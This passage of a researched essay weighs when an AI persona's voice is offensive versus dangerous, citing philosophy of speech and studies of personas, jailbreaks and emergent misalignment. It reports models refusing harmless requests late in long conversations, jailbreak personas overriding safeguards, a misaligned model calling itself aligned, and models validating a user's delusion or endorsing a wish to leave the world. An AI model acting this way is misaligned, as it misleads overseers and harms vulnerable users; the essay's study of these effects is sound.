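Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) reject Rudner's argument in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* They argue that the possibility of error doesn't by itself require scientists to use social values, and that using them would make conclusions less justified because people have no shared way to settle disagreements about values. Their argument works best for questions such as whether the chemical dioxin raises cancer rates in animals. It could also apply to whether a persona makes its listeners more hostile. It helps much less with whether a speech disregards human dignity,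 because answering that already requires a value judgement.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies inductive risk, the risk of harm from reaching a wrong conclusion, to conclusions drawn from machine-learning tests, which can influence policy even when nobody is making an immediate decision. If developers wrongly concluded from Shen and colleagues' ranking that traditional personas are dangerous, an assistant might refuse to speak for religious users, but if they wrongly dismissed the ranking, more people might encounter demeaning speech.

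### Models as judges

Because GPT-4o-mini both wrote and scored the replies, Shen and colleagues had four models from other companies rescore the 1,472 harmful replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 classed 70% of them as harmful, and DeepSeek-V3.2 classed 92%. Three people also labelled 60 samples. Their labels matched GPT-4o-mini's on 89% of all the replies and on 93% of those it had classed as harmful. They also classed as harmful about a quarter of the persona replies that GPT-4o-mini had not.

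This agreement is good evidence that different judges can apply the definition fairly consistently. It doesn't show that the definition is right, because all the judges used the same one and the human judges practised on ten examples first. Someone who rejects the definition could accept that the judges applied it consistently and still disagree that the characters it covers are harmful.

Other studies have found less agreement. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, built more than 1.3 million sentences from standard parts so that they could change only the target of an insult. They ran the sentences through seven hate speech detectors. The average score for hateful sentences about "woke people" ranged from 0.417 on OpenAI's moderation service to 0.943 on Mistral's. With a limit of 0.6, a sentence with the average score would count as hateful on three systems and pass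 on the other four. For Christians, the averages ranged from 0.588 to 0.970. Some of the difference may come from how each company's scale works, but a developer that used a single limit would still get different rules from different suppliers.

A classifier can score well on standard tests and still treat groups unequally. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examined four model-based classifiers that each scored above 95% on a well-known hate-speech test. They still required different amounts of evidence depending on which group a sentence was about.

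Agreement figures can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six model judges assess the same replies in six languages. On replies to requests for advice or automated decisions, one judge's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time. But it gave nearly every reply the same verdict, so most of the matches would have happened by chance. It scored 0.09 on a measure that corrects for this, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

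The judges were generally more consistent on requests about violence and crime, and four of the six scored at least 0.75 for safety. However, most replies to those requests were refusals or standard warnings, which are easy to judge, and a speech by a fierce nationalist is likely to be harder.

Irrelevant details can change whether a model classes something as harmful. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), about 30% of decisions could change when researchers altered only the random number used to start a model's training. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) found that giving small models a personality type changed what they labelled hateful. A developer that uses a model to judge personas therefore has to choose that model's persona as well. Human raters also disagree, but a company can ask them to explain their reasons to each other.

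### An adjustable safety setting

Shen and colleagues also trained models that let users choose how to balance safety against adherence to a persona. Each training example had two labels from 1 to 5, one for safety and one for adherence. The examples ranged from replies that ignored the persona to replies that followed it to the point of harmful speech. Some had been revised in an attempt to keep the character's values while respecting human dignity. After training, users can request any combination of the two labels.

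The settings mostly worked, but raising safety could reduce adherence. When Shen and colleagues kept the adherence setting at 5 on one model, Qwen3-14B, and raised the safety setting from 1 to 5, measured safety rose from 0.36 to 0.80 and measured adherence fell from 0.96 to 0.68. On Llama3.1-8B, the safety setting made little difference.

In one example, the character is a descendant of German army officers, commenting on a naval shipbuilder's stock-market launch. With safety set to 5 and adherence to 1, he discusses advantages and concerns without taking a side. With the settings reversed, he welcomes a new era of German dominance and wants critics to tremble. With both at 3, he is proud of his family and the company, but he is more pleasant, partly because he also praises human rights and respect for diverse perspectives, which are among UNESCO's principles.

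This gives users a real choice, though Shen and colleagues suggest that whoever runs the model could set safety to a medium or high level in advance. They argue that even the lowest setting adds little risk, because it only reproduces what the original model would say with the same persona. A version trained without the least safe examples scored 0.69 for safety at that setting, up from 0.41, but its adherence fell from 0.94 to 0.78.

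The researchers have already decided what counts as safe, whatever level a user picks. A user who wants the officers' descendant to be courteous and peaceful but indifferent to diversity cannot set those traits separately.

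## How to tell an offensive voice from a dangerous one

A single harmfulness score can hide the difference between offensive and harmful speech. Offence is the distress, disgust or insult that someone feels in response to speech. Harm is a setback to someone's interests, and it can happen without their noticing. A charming doctor persona that gives bad advice may harm a patient who enjoyed the conversation, while an obscene limerick may disgust a reader without harming her.

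Four philosophers offer the main ways to tell an offensive voice from a dangerous one. They wrote mostly about what the state may punish, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to a company that declines to write a speech.

### Mill and the corn dealer

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that only harm to others justifies restricting someone's freedom. He protected opinions more than actions, but not in every setting. In his example, a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but someone who shouts this to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house may deserve punishment, because there the words encourage the mob to attack.

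An assistant rarely knows the situation in which its words will be used. A user who wants a furious speech against landlords could be writing a play or standing outside a landlord's door. The best clues to danger are usually in the request itself, such as a real name, an address or a time.

Mill's principle also gives little guidance until someone decides what counts as harm, and the philosopher Pogge (2006) accuses Mill of stretching the notion to fit the prejudices of the day. *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech* (Langton, 2026) takes up a related objection from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, that every liberty exposes other people to some disadvantage, so people have to decide which liberties matter more. For example, a rule against heckling takes away one freedom to speak to protect a more valuable one.

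### Feinberg and the bus

Mill didn't think offence alone could justify a ban. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg disagreed, and *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (Simpson, 2018) sets out Feinberg's argument. Feinberg imagines a passenger on a bus, on her way to an important appointment, while people nearby eat vomit or mutilate a corpse. They don't injure her, but she can't leave and can't think about anything else. Feinberg compares this to a nuisance such as a stench, which restricts people's freedom by taking over their attention. He concludes that preventing serious offence is always a good reason for a criminal ban, if the ban would probably work and no less burdensome method would work as well.

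Other reasons can outweigh the offence. Feinberg considers how strongly people feel it, how long it lasts, how many feel it and how easily they could avoid it. He also asks whether they chose to risk it, whether the speaker acted out of malice and how valuable the conduct is.

Most of these factors favor a character that a user requests and can dismiss with one line. The same character appearing unasked in a bank's chat window is closer to the bus example. Malice is harder to judge. *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?* argues that a model's insult has no malice behind it, but a user who requests the insult and sends it to a colleague may be malicious.

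Feinberg gives little support to people who are upset just to know that a blasphemous role-play exists somewhere. In a passage that MIT OpenCourseWare reproduces, he argues that anyone who wants to punish harmless acts that nobody witnesses must appeal either to offence or to legal moralism, the view that the law may punish conduct simply for being immoral. He rejects legal moralism, and offence is a weak ground when nobody has to watch.

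Simpson accepts that offence can limit people's freedom but thinks that regulating offence probably produces more of it. He separates the immediate shock from the feeling that follows when someone dwells on what happened. A woman who glimpses a man's genitals when his clothes slip on a sports field gets the same shock as one who meets a flasher, but only the second is likely to stay seriously troubled. Simpson conjectures that legal rules against offence encourage people to take offence. If he is right, a developer that withdrew a character whenever enough people complained could end up with more complaints.

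### Waldron and visible hatred

In *Dignity and Defamation*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends hate-speech laws because they protect a public good, the visible assurance that every member of a society can live without abuse, discrimination or violence on grounds such as race or religion. He thinks we should worry about losing that assurance, rather than about offence. A poster saying that a minority doesn't belong undermines it for every member of that minority who walks past. He is therefore more concerned with what people print, paste up or post than with what they blurt out in anger.

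Waldron limits this argument in two ways. According to a University of Oxford summary, a cartoon that shows a religious leader as a terrorist may cause offence, but it isn't the same as attacking the standing of the leader's followers. He would also confine bans to questions that a society has settled, such as racial equality, and leave current controversies open to debate.

Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, objected that bans on hate speech weaken the authority of other laws, because a racist has less reason to accept a law against discrimination if the state first stopped him from arguing against it. Waldron replies that, with enough safeguards, the loss of authority is tiny and worth bearing. Lepoutre makes a more practical objection in *Hate Speech in Public Discourse*, accepting that hate speech attacks people's dignity but arguing that answering it protects them better than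 banning it. Bousquet (2022), who defends Waldron's kind of approach in *Words That Harm*, concedes that its supporters have to show both that hate speech can erode dignity and that regulation can protect it.

*The Harm in Hate Speech*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes Waldron's description of hate speech as acts "performed in public, with a public orientation". Grok's praise of Hitler on X fits that description. A nationalist monologue in a private chat doesn't, because it doesn't change what people see in public. But the user can post the monologue, and an assistant can write many more like it.

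### Langton and the speaker's authority

Some speech changes what people may do, but only if the speaker has the authority. A referee can rule a player offside, and a parent can set a bedtime by saying "bed at eight", but the same words from a spectator or a ten-year-old brother have no such effect.

Rae Langton, a philosopher at Cambridge, argued in 1993 that pornography can subordinate women if it has authority over how its audience thinks about sex, because it can then rank women as inferior and give men permission to mistreat them. That would be a wrong in itself, apart from any violence that followed. In recent work, she suggests that people could answer harmful speech by undermining the power that makes it harmful, as well as by contradicting it. The speech would then be like a will that nobody witnessed, which breaks no law but has no legal effect.

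The usual reply is that most bigots, like a man shouting abuse at a bus stop, hold no office and so have no authority. Cousens answers that the norms of an unequal society give members of privileged groups the authority to speak this way. Another answer is that listeners grant authority by not challenging a claim. Langton (2015), in *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act*, includes both a real doctor and a quack among her examples of speakers with authority.

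It is doubtful that an assistant has this authority. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) reports the view that language systems have no authority to make legal or ceremonial changes, such as marrying a couple. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) aren't sure that chatbots can even assert things in the full sense, and propose calling what chatbots do "proto-assertion".

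But the quack doctor has authority as long as his patients believe him. In *AI Romance and Misogyny*, Holdier and Weirich apply Langton's argument to apps that offer a romantic partner. They suggest that such an app could gain authority from its popularity, from the backing of a large technology company, or from users who go along with it. They compare it to a traffic light, which drivers obey because a public body backs it. They also accept that the app might not gain this authority if people treated it as a game.

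This is a reason to be stricter about an assistant's own voice, which people may treat as an expert's, than about characters they knowingly requested. A tutor or long-term companion probably keeps more of its authority when it plays a character, because the user already relies on it.

### A test for risk

Taken together, these arguments suggest seven questions to ask about a voice:

| Question | What to look for |
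|---|---|
| Who could be hurt? | The user, the people the voice talks about, or strangers |
| By what route? | Instructions, incitement, dependence, public degradation, or only the unpleasantness of hearing it |
| How likely is it? | The chance of a harm that wouldn't have happened anyway |
| How bad would it be? | A lost evening, a lost job or a lost life |
| How many people would it affect? | Everyone exposed, including readers of any copies |
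| Did they consent? | Whether they are adults who understood the choice |
| What would refusing cost? | Lost knowledge, art, practice or political argument, and who loses it |

If the only objection to a voice is that someone would hate to hear it, the voice is offensive rather than dangerous, and the remedy is usually to keep it away from that person. An operator can leave it off by default, label it and make it easy to stop. When a user requests the voice in private, most of the offence is removed because the people who would hate it don't hear it. Privacy removes less of the harm from a dangerous voice, because the user's consent doesn't cover anyone the user goes on to hurt.

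The size of an assistant's audience makes small risks matter. Suppose that users ask for fierce political characters 20 million times a year, and that one request in a million leads to an injury that wouldn't otherwise have happened. That is 20 injuries a year from conversations that almost always looked harmless. Suppose also that one refusal in 20 deprives someone of help they can't easily get elsewhere. (All these figures are invented.)

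| Policy | Requests refused | Injuries prevented | People who lose useful help | Losses for each injury prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every request | 20 million | 20 | 1 million | 50,000 |
| Refuse the 1% with warning signs, if these account for 80% of injuries | 200,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 625 |

If requests grew tenfold, the blanket policy would prevent 200 injuries and deny 10 million people some help, which is still 50,000 people for each injury prevented. A large audience therefore doesn't by itself justify refusal, but it does make a more precise rule worth developing.

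An injury rate below one in a million conversations is hard to verify. At a rate of one in a million, a developer that tested 10,000 conversations would have a 99% chance of seeing no injury. To be 95% confident that the true rate was lower, it would need about 3 million conversations without an injury, and some way to find out what every user did next.

Some effects also have to be judged across many conversations. A thousand posters might make a minority in a town feel much less safe, even if one poster would have little effect. Refusals can also add up, since an unpopular religion loses far more if every assistant refuses to write for it than if one does.

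### Five voices

| Voice | Who could be hurt | Main route | Main cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulgar satirist | People the jokes are about | Someone posts the jokes or sends them to a target | Comedy and mockery of the powerful |
| Communist or monarchist columnist | People who would lose out under the policies | Readers are persuaded and vote | Political argument, for one side more than another |
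| Slaveholder in a history lesson | Pupils, especially descendants of enslaved people | A tutor they trust voices contempt for them | An honest account of how people defended slavery |
| Recruiter for a violent movement | The movement's targets, and the recruit | A listener joins or helps | Scenes for novelists and practice for youth workers |
| Romantic companion offered to a minor | The minor | Dependence, sexual content, a false idea of what a partner is | Little, if other kinds of company remain |

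**The satirist.** An obscene sketch about the Pope will offend many Catholics, but the user asked for it and nobody else has to read it. The test lets an assistant write it on request, but not in a bank's chat window. The test is stricter if the joke is that Catholics are vermin and the user wants 500 versions to post under local news stories, because the sketch then publicly attacks a group's standing. A joke that mocks a belief so savagely that believers hear an attack on themselves falls between these cases. Waldron's distinction between a faith and its followers is clear in principle, but many believers don't experience the two as separate.

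A column in a communist's voice may appal someone who fled a communist state, and one in a monarchist's voice may appal someone whose family a king imprisoned. Their distress is a reason to label the columns, not to refuse to write them. People could also suffer serious harm, such as losing property or rights, if either programme won, but the columns could contribute to that only by persuading readers, who can hear the other side and vote against it. Refusing the columns because they might persuade people would mean refusing political argument in general. Mill adds that silencing an opinion also harms the people who reject it, because they lose the chance to find out they were wrong or to understand better why they were right. The columns become dangerous if they urge readers to storm the parliament, or if a campaign passes off thousands of them as letters from ordinary citizens.

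A pupil whose tutor plays a slaveholder in a lesson is in much the same position as Feinberg's bus passenger. She didn't choose the character and can't easily leave, and she hears it from a tutor whose job is to be right. But pupils who never hear how confidently people defended slavery may not understand how it lasted. Under the test, the role is easier to justify if the tutor announces it, a pupil can stop it, and the tutor answers the slaveholder afterwards in its own voice. He can call slavery "a positive good", as the American senator John C. Calhoun did in 1837, but he shouldn't address a Black pupil as property. The test doesn't show how vivid to make him. A mild slaveholder falsifies the history, while a convincing one could hurt a particular 13-year-old. A teacher who knows the class will judge that better than someone applying a general rule.

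A recruiter in a private chat has no mob to stir up, as Mill's speaker did, but it can ask about one listener's grievances, answer his doubts and carry on the next evening. Even if success is very rare, people who never agreed to the risk could die. The test therefore rules out a character that tries to recruit the user to a real violent movement. It allows a scene in which an invented recruiter tries to persuade another character, and an operator could let youth workers whose identity it has checked talk to the recruiter directly. The difficult case is a novelist who needs a speech persuasive enough to explain why an intelligent boy would join, because a more persuasive speech would also be more effective propaganda if someone copied it out of the book.

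Mill lets people take risks with their own lives only if they are "of full age", so a child's request for a romantic companion doesn't count as consent in the way an adult's would. Holdier and Weirich point out that a romantic app never rejects its user or gets tired, and that one such app lets users adjust a girlfriend's personality on a scale from "shy" to "flirty". They argue that this wrongs women regardless of its measured effects, and they make no claim about those effects. A teenager who has never had a partner seems especially likely to expect real partners to behave the same way. Refusing denies the teenager little, because the same assistant can still be a tutor or a character in an adventure story, so the test rules the companion out.

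Enforcing that verdict is harder, because the assistant may not know who is a minor. Suppose a romance app has a million users, 5% of them under 18, and an age check that stops 90% of the minors but wrongly blocks 4% of the adults. The check would keep out 45,000 minors and 38,000 adults. Most people would probably accept that trade-off for a romance app, but the test gives no way to decide how many adults it is fair to shut out for each child protected.

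### A case that divides the philosophers

Suppose a man asks his assistant every night to play a character who agrees with him that a minority in his town is subhuman. He is an adult, he chose the character and nobody overhears. Feinberg's principle doesn't apply, because there is no unwilling witness to offend. Waldron's argument doesn't apply directly, since nothing hateful appears in public. Mill would not interfere until the man's conduct affected other people.

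Langton's argument supports the opposite conclusion if the man has come to treat the character as an adviser, because he may have given it the authority to rank his neighbours and to permit him to treat them accordingly. If he also rents out flats in the town, a family from that minority could lose a home without knowing about the conversation. The test shows who could be hurt and how, but not how likely the harm is. To find that out, a developer would have to monitor what the man says in private.

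## Whether playing a character causes harm

A developer can learn something about the likelihood of harm without reading private chats by giving a model a character and counting how often it then agrees to harmful requests. Researchers can also randomly assign people to different chatbots and measure what changes. The first method has produced far more evidence about personas, but a model agreeing to a harmful request in a laboratory doesn't mean that anyone gets hurt.

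### Distance from the default assistant

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped 275 character archetypes, including a jester, a hermit and a demon, inside three openly available models. Each model played every character, answering the same 240 questions under five different instructions per character, while the team recorded its internal activity as long lists of numbers. Averaging these lists over a character's answers gives the character a position, like a point on a map, which researchers can compare with those of other characters.

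The characters differed most along nearly the same direction in all three models. Ghosts and bards were towards one end, and reviewers and consultants were towards the other end, which the default assistant was very close to. The Assistant Axis is the line from the average character to the default assistant.

To test for harm, Lu and colleagues had a model play a character, answer an unrelated question, and then respond to a harmful request, such as one for advice on committing a crime. They used 440 different requests. The further the first answer was from the assistant's end of the scale, the more often the model gave a harmful reply. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, which means distance explains only about 15–27% of the variation.

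Whether playing a character causes harm depends partly on the character. In one study, angel and demon personas were about equally far from the default assistant persona, but the demon led to more harmful replies. Answers close to the assistant persona very rarely led to harmful replies. The researchers interpret this to mean that leaving the default persona makes harmful traits possible, and the character then determines whether they appear.

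They also tested existing jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, that told the model to be someone happy to help with the harmful request. These got harmful answers 65–89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same kinds of request without a persona. Because these personas were written to defeat the safeguards, the figures show what hostile personas can do rather than the effect of a typical one.

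The team could reduce the harm by setting a minimum position on the axis:

new activity = h + v × max(τ − ⟨h, v⟩, 0)

Here h is the model's activity at one layer, v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it and τ is the minimum. To use invented numbers, if the minimum is 10, the formula moves a reply at 4 up by 6 and leaves a reply at 12 alone. Applying the formula to several layers at once cut harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% in two of the models, without lowering their scores for following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

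None of those four tests measured how well the models still played characters. A limit that restrains the demon character could also make the bard duller. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives some reason to expect this, because it found that the switch from assistant to role-play may partly use the same internal machinery as the switch from assistant to storytelling.

Models also moved away from the assistant's end when nobody had asked them to play a character. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to it when helping with code or writing, but moved away in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. One model told a user whose family was worried about him that he wasn't losing touch with reality. Another endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. Other AI models played most of these users, and the three models tested were much weaker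 than today's leading assistants. But the examples show that banning personas wouldn't remove this risk, because a model can also give such replies in its default voice.

### Playing a part and being trained into one

A character that a user requests lasts no longer than the conversation. An operator can make a character part of the model itself by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples.

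Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, did this with 95 copies of a small Llama model, training each to be one character. Before the training, the model refused 98% of harmful requests. Afterwards, the copies refused 75% on average, but the average hides large differences:

| Character | Harmful requests refused after training |
|---|---|
| Freddy Krueger, a murderer in horror films | 23.5% |
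| Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast* | 44.7% |
| Stephen Hawking | 88.9% |
| Queen Catherine | 94.0% |

Fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken a model's refusals. This may explain the small drop for Queen Catherine, but it can't easily explain the 70-point gap between her and Krueger.

Zhao and colleagues prevented much of the loss of safety. For each character, they identified the training examples that seemed to encourage unsafe behaviour more than they taught the role, and kept the model close to its original behaviour on those examples. Across ten characters and three safety tests, the average refusal rate was 87%, compared with 73% after ordinary training and 95% before character training. The characters were just as convincing. An operator who wants a permanent villain can therefore avoid some of the loss of safety, but would need to test each character separately.

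Training can also give a model a bad character that nobody intended. Researchers found in 2025 that teaching a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers about unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of such misalignment inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained it on thousands of examples of bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on the bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank, among other things, to a user who asked for ways to make money quickly.

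The team then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activity into features that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The strongest responded to speech by morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm. Turning up the toxic persona feature made the ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down made the badly trained versions behave better.

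The feature also worked as an early warning, because its activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the team's behavioural tests found anything wrong. About 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, though Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds may be harder to reverse.

Later work supports the idea that training brings out characters the model had already learned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of directions that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking them during harmful fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without that fine-tuning raised the rate to as high as 45.4%.

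A developer might consider removing villains from the training text if they supply these characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features in four open models. Many were about villains, domination and abuse. But fine-tuning the models on such human-written documents mostly made them incoherent and didn't reliably make them misaligned, even when the team turned each document into the answer to a question.

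Questions and answers that another model wrote from the same documents did have an effect, producing up to 10.4% misaligned answers in one model, compared with 4.0% when the source documents were random. Training on text about villains may not be enough to make a model villainous unless it also learns to answer as one. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role. They didn't test the effect of leaving villains out of the original training text, which would also exclude a great deal of literature.

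A model with a bad character may not describe itself as bad. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a model on six kinds of harmful material and found that some versions gave harmful answers while identifying themselves as aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that this kind of training can also damage a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. If so, such training might make a model worse at playing good characters, as well as more inclined to play bad ones.

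Training a model to adopt a good character can also improve its behavior in areas the training didn't cover. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, started with a small model that gave unsafe answers more than 90% of the time. They trained copies of it to follow one of four short constitutions. Three came from ethical traditions based on consequences, duties and virtues, and the fourth described an assistant that defers to human authority. They trained some copies only on safety examples about harassment, and others only on examples about illegal acts.

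Even the worst of these narrowly trained copies gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often on a general safety test. Most of the copies also picked up the outlook they were trained on. For example, those trained on the consequentialist constitution agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about duty. The deferential constitution produced the least safe of the broadly trained models, which somewhat supports Carlsmith's worry about characters that simply obey. However, the study used one small, old model and tested its outlook mainly by asking whether it agreed with written statements.

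### Characters that fade

Most studies of personas test a single reply, which is a poor guide to how a companion behaves over months of conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models playing eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. As the conversations went on, the models sounded less like the characters and more the way they do without a persona. This happened faster when users asked for practical help, such as recipes or travel plans, than when they interviewed the character about itself.

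At the start, the models answered harmful questions more often in character than in their default voice. As the characters faded, refusals rose towards the usual level. But in the interview conversations, the models also began refusing harmless requests. After 102 rounds as a witch from a television series, one model refused to explain how to stage a massacre for a TV show, although it had done so at the start.

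Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, see this fading as a limit on users' choices. They gave three models a sarcastic persona and a cold, impersonal one, and both drifted back towards the default over 100 turns. A patient may reasonably want medical information without sympathy, but find that the assistant gradually stops giving it that way.

An assistant's default manner can also change during a long session. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models partway through a real 1,242-turn programming session. In 17 of the models, the usual assistant manner weakened by at least 0.3 points on a 3-point scale. For example, a model that would normally say it had no preferences might name Python as its favourite language. This change was not a sign of danger, and one short reminder usually reversed it.

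These results seem to conflict with the simulated conversations in which models drifted from their default towards harmful replies. The subject of the conversation may explain the difference. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, so practical questions should bring it back towards the assistant and emotional ones should draw it away. People rarely ask a romantic companion practical questions, so it may get less of the steadying effect those questions seem to have.

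### The cost to fiction

Training a model to be safe may make its villains worse. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked 18 model versions to play 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another model looked for places where each performance contradicted the character and gave each fault a severity from 1 to 5. The score was:

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

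D is the total severity of the faults, Dₘ is the severity of the worst one, and T is the number of turns the character spoke. A four-turn performance with two faults, of severity 2 and 3, would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8.

| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

The biggest drop came between flawed heroes and egoists, so the models had trouble with ordinary selfishness as well as evil. In a scene where a scheming fairy queen tries to get into a rival king's tower, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with physical threats instead of the manipulation that made the characters frightening. A novelist who needs a persuasive recruiter or a charming fraud could have the same problem.

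Yi and colleagues blame safety training, because models did badly on traits such as deceit and hypocrisy that the training discourages. This is plausible, but they didn't compare versions of the same model with and without that training. Safety training also doesn't easily explain why villains described as loyal lost more points on average than those described as cruel, since there is no obvious reason it would discourage loyalty. Some villains may simply be harder to write because they have mixed motives.

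### Political persuasion

The largest experiments on people test whether chatbots can change political views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

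Personalisation added less than one point on average. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most successful instruction was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) found that personal information mattered more. In short debates involving 900 people, GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human opponents when it had details like a participant's age and politics, but not when it lacked them. The study was much smaller than the British experiments and compared GPT-4 with human debaters, so the British experiments are probably a better guide to how much personalisation adds to a chatbot that is already arguing a case.

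Effects on support for real candidates can be smaller. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before the 2024 US presidential election. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar chatbots had effects of around 10 points in Canada and Poland.

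All three studies asked people to have a political conversation, while the eight-week experiment with a slanted general assistant found almost no effect because politics seldom came up. None of the three studies compared one character with another, so they show that a chatbot arguing a side can persuade people, but not that it would persuade more of them as a preacher or a party loyalist. If the persuasion comes mostly from facts, a calm assistant with a long list of statistics could easily be more persuasive than a zealot.

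### Companions and children

The best-known cases involving children concern Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters mostly created by other users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to make children dependent, that the chatbot had engaged him in sexual role-play, and that it had failed to get him help. Other families made similar claims.

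These are allegations. In May 2025, the federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let most of the claims go ahead, but a court at that stage assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so those cases ended without a trial on whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. Zhao and colleagues cite the boy's death as a reason to study role-play, but note that no definitive evidence directly linked the AI to it.

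The company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. It announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In December it said a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that it would not transfer the accounts or data of under-18s. The bankruptcy doesn't establish that the characters caused harm either.

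Even a trial might not have isolated the effect of the persona, because the complaints were also about age checks, sexual content and how the service responded to a child in crisis. A company could get all of these wrong without offering fictional characters. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old made similar allegations about ChatGPT, a general assistant.

Controlled evidence comes mostly from adults. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks, including one with a neutral voice and another with a more engaging one. People who chose to use it more were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, though they may have used it more because they were already lonely. Researchers couldn't ethically assign teenagers at random to a romantic companion to test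 whether it harms them, so evidence about children will probably remain weaker than evidence about adults.

### Which characters are risky

The strongest evidence of harm concerns characters whose main trait is hurting people, such as the demon and Freddy Krueger. Playing them made models more likely to help with harmful requests. The risk seems greatest when an operator trains a model into such a role, because the change then affects every conversation and a user can't end it by asking the model to stop. The case against a villain that a user requests for a scene is weaker, especially if the model still refuses dangerous requests made outside the story.

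There is also some evidence against having an AI play an intimate confidant for someone who is isolated or in distress. The simulated conversations show how a model can encourage withdrawal from other people, and the lawsuits allege that something similar happened to real children. Nobody knows how often this happens, but the evidence is enough to justify caution with minors.

Much of the suspicion of other characters rests on assumption. The characters least like the default assistant included zealots, fools and narcissists in two of the models that Lu and colleagues mapped, but they included poets and pirates in the third, and the angel shows that a character can be unlike the assistant without being dangerous. Sarcasm that comes from training on bad advice is linked to emergent misalignment, but that doesn't show that a user who asks for a sarcastic film review is at any risk. The case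 against traditional and religious characters depends heavily on Shen and colleagues' harm rates, and therefore on their scoring standard.

None of these experiments measured whether an AI playing a recruiter for a violent movement recruits anyone, and a realistic test would be too dangerous to run.

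## How far cultures disagree about unacceptable speech

When developers can't measure harm, they often ask people whether a reply is acceptable, and the result depends on whom they ask. An assistant could follow one worldwide boundary if people everywhere drew it in roughly the same place. Researchers have tested whether they do by having people in different countries rate the same text.

Few of these studies covered personas. Most used social media comments or an assistant's ordinary replies, so they show how people judge the words a character might say but not how they would judge the character.

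### The same comments in 21 countries

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found social media comments in English. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale. The team grouped the countries into eight regions, and at least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

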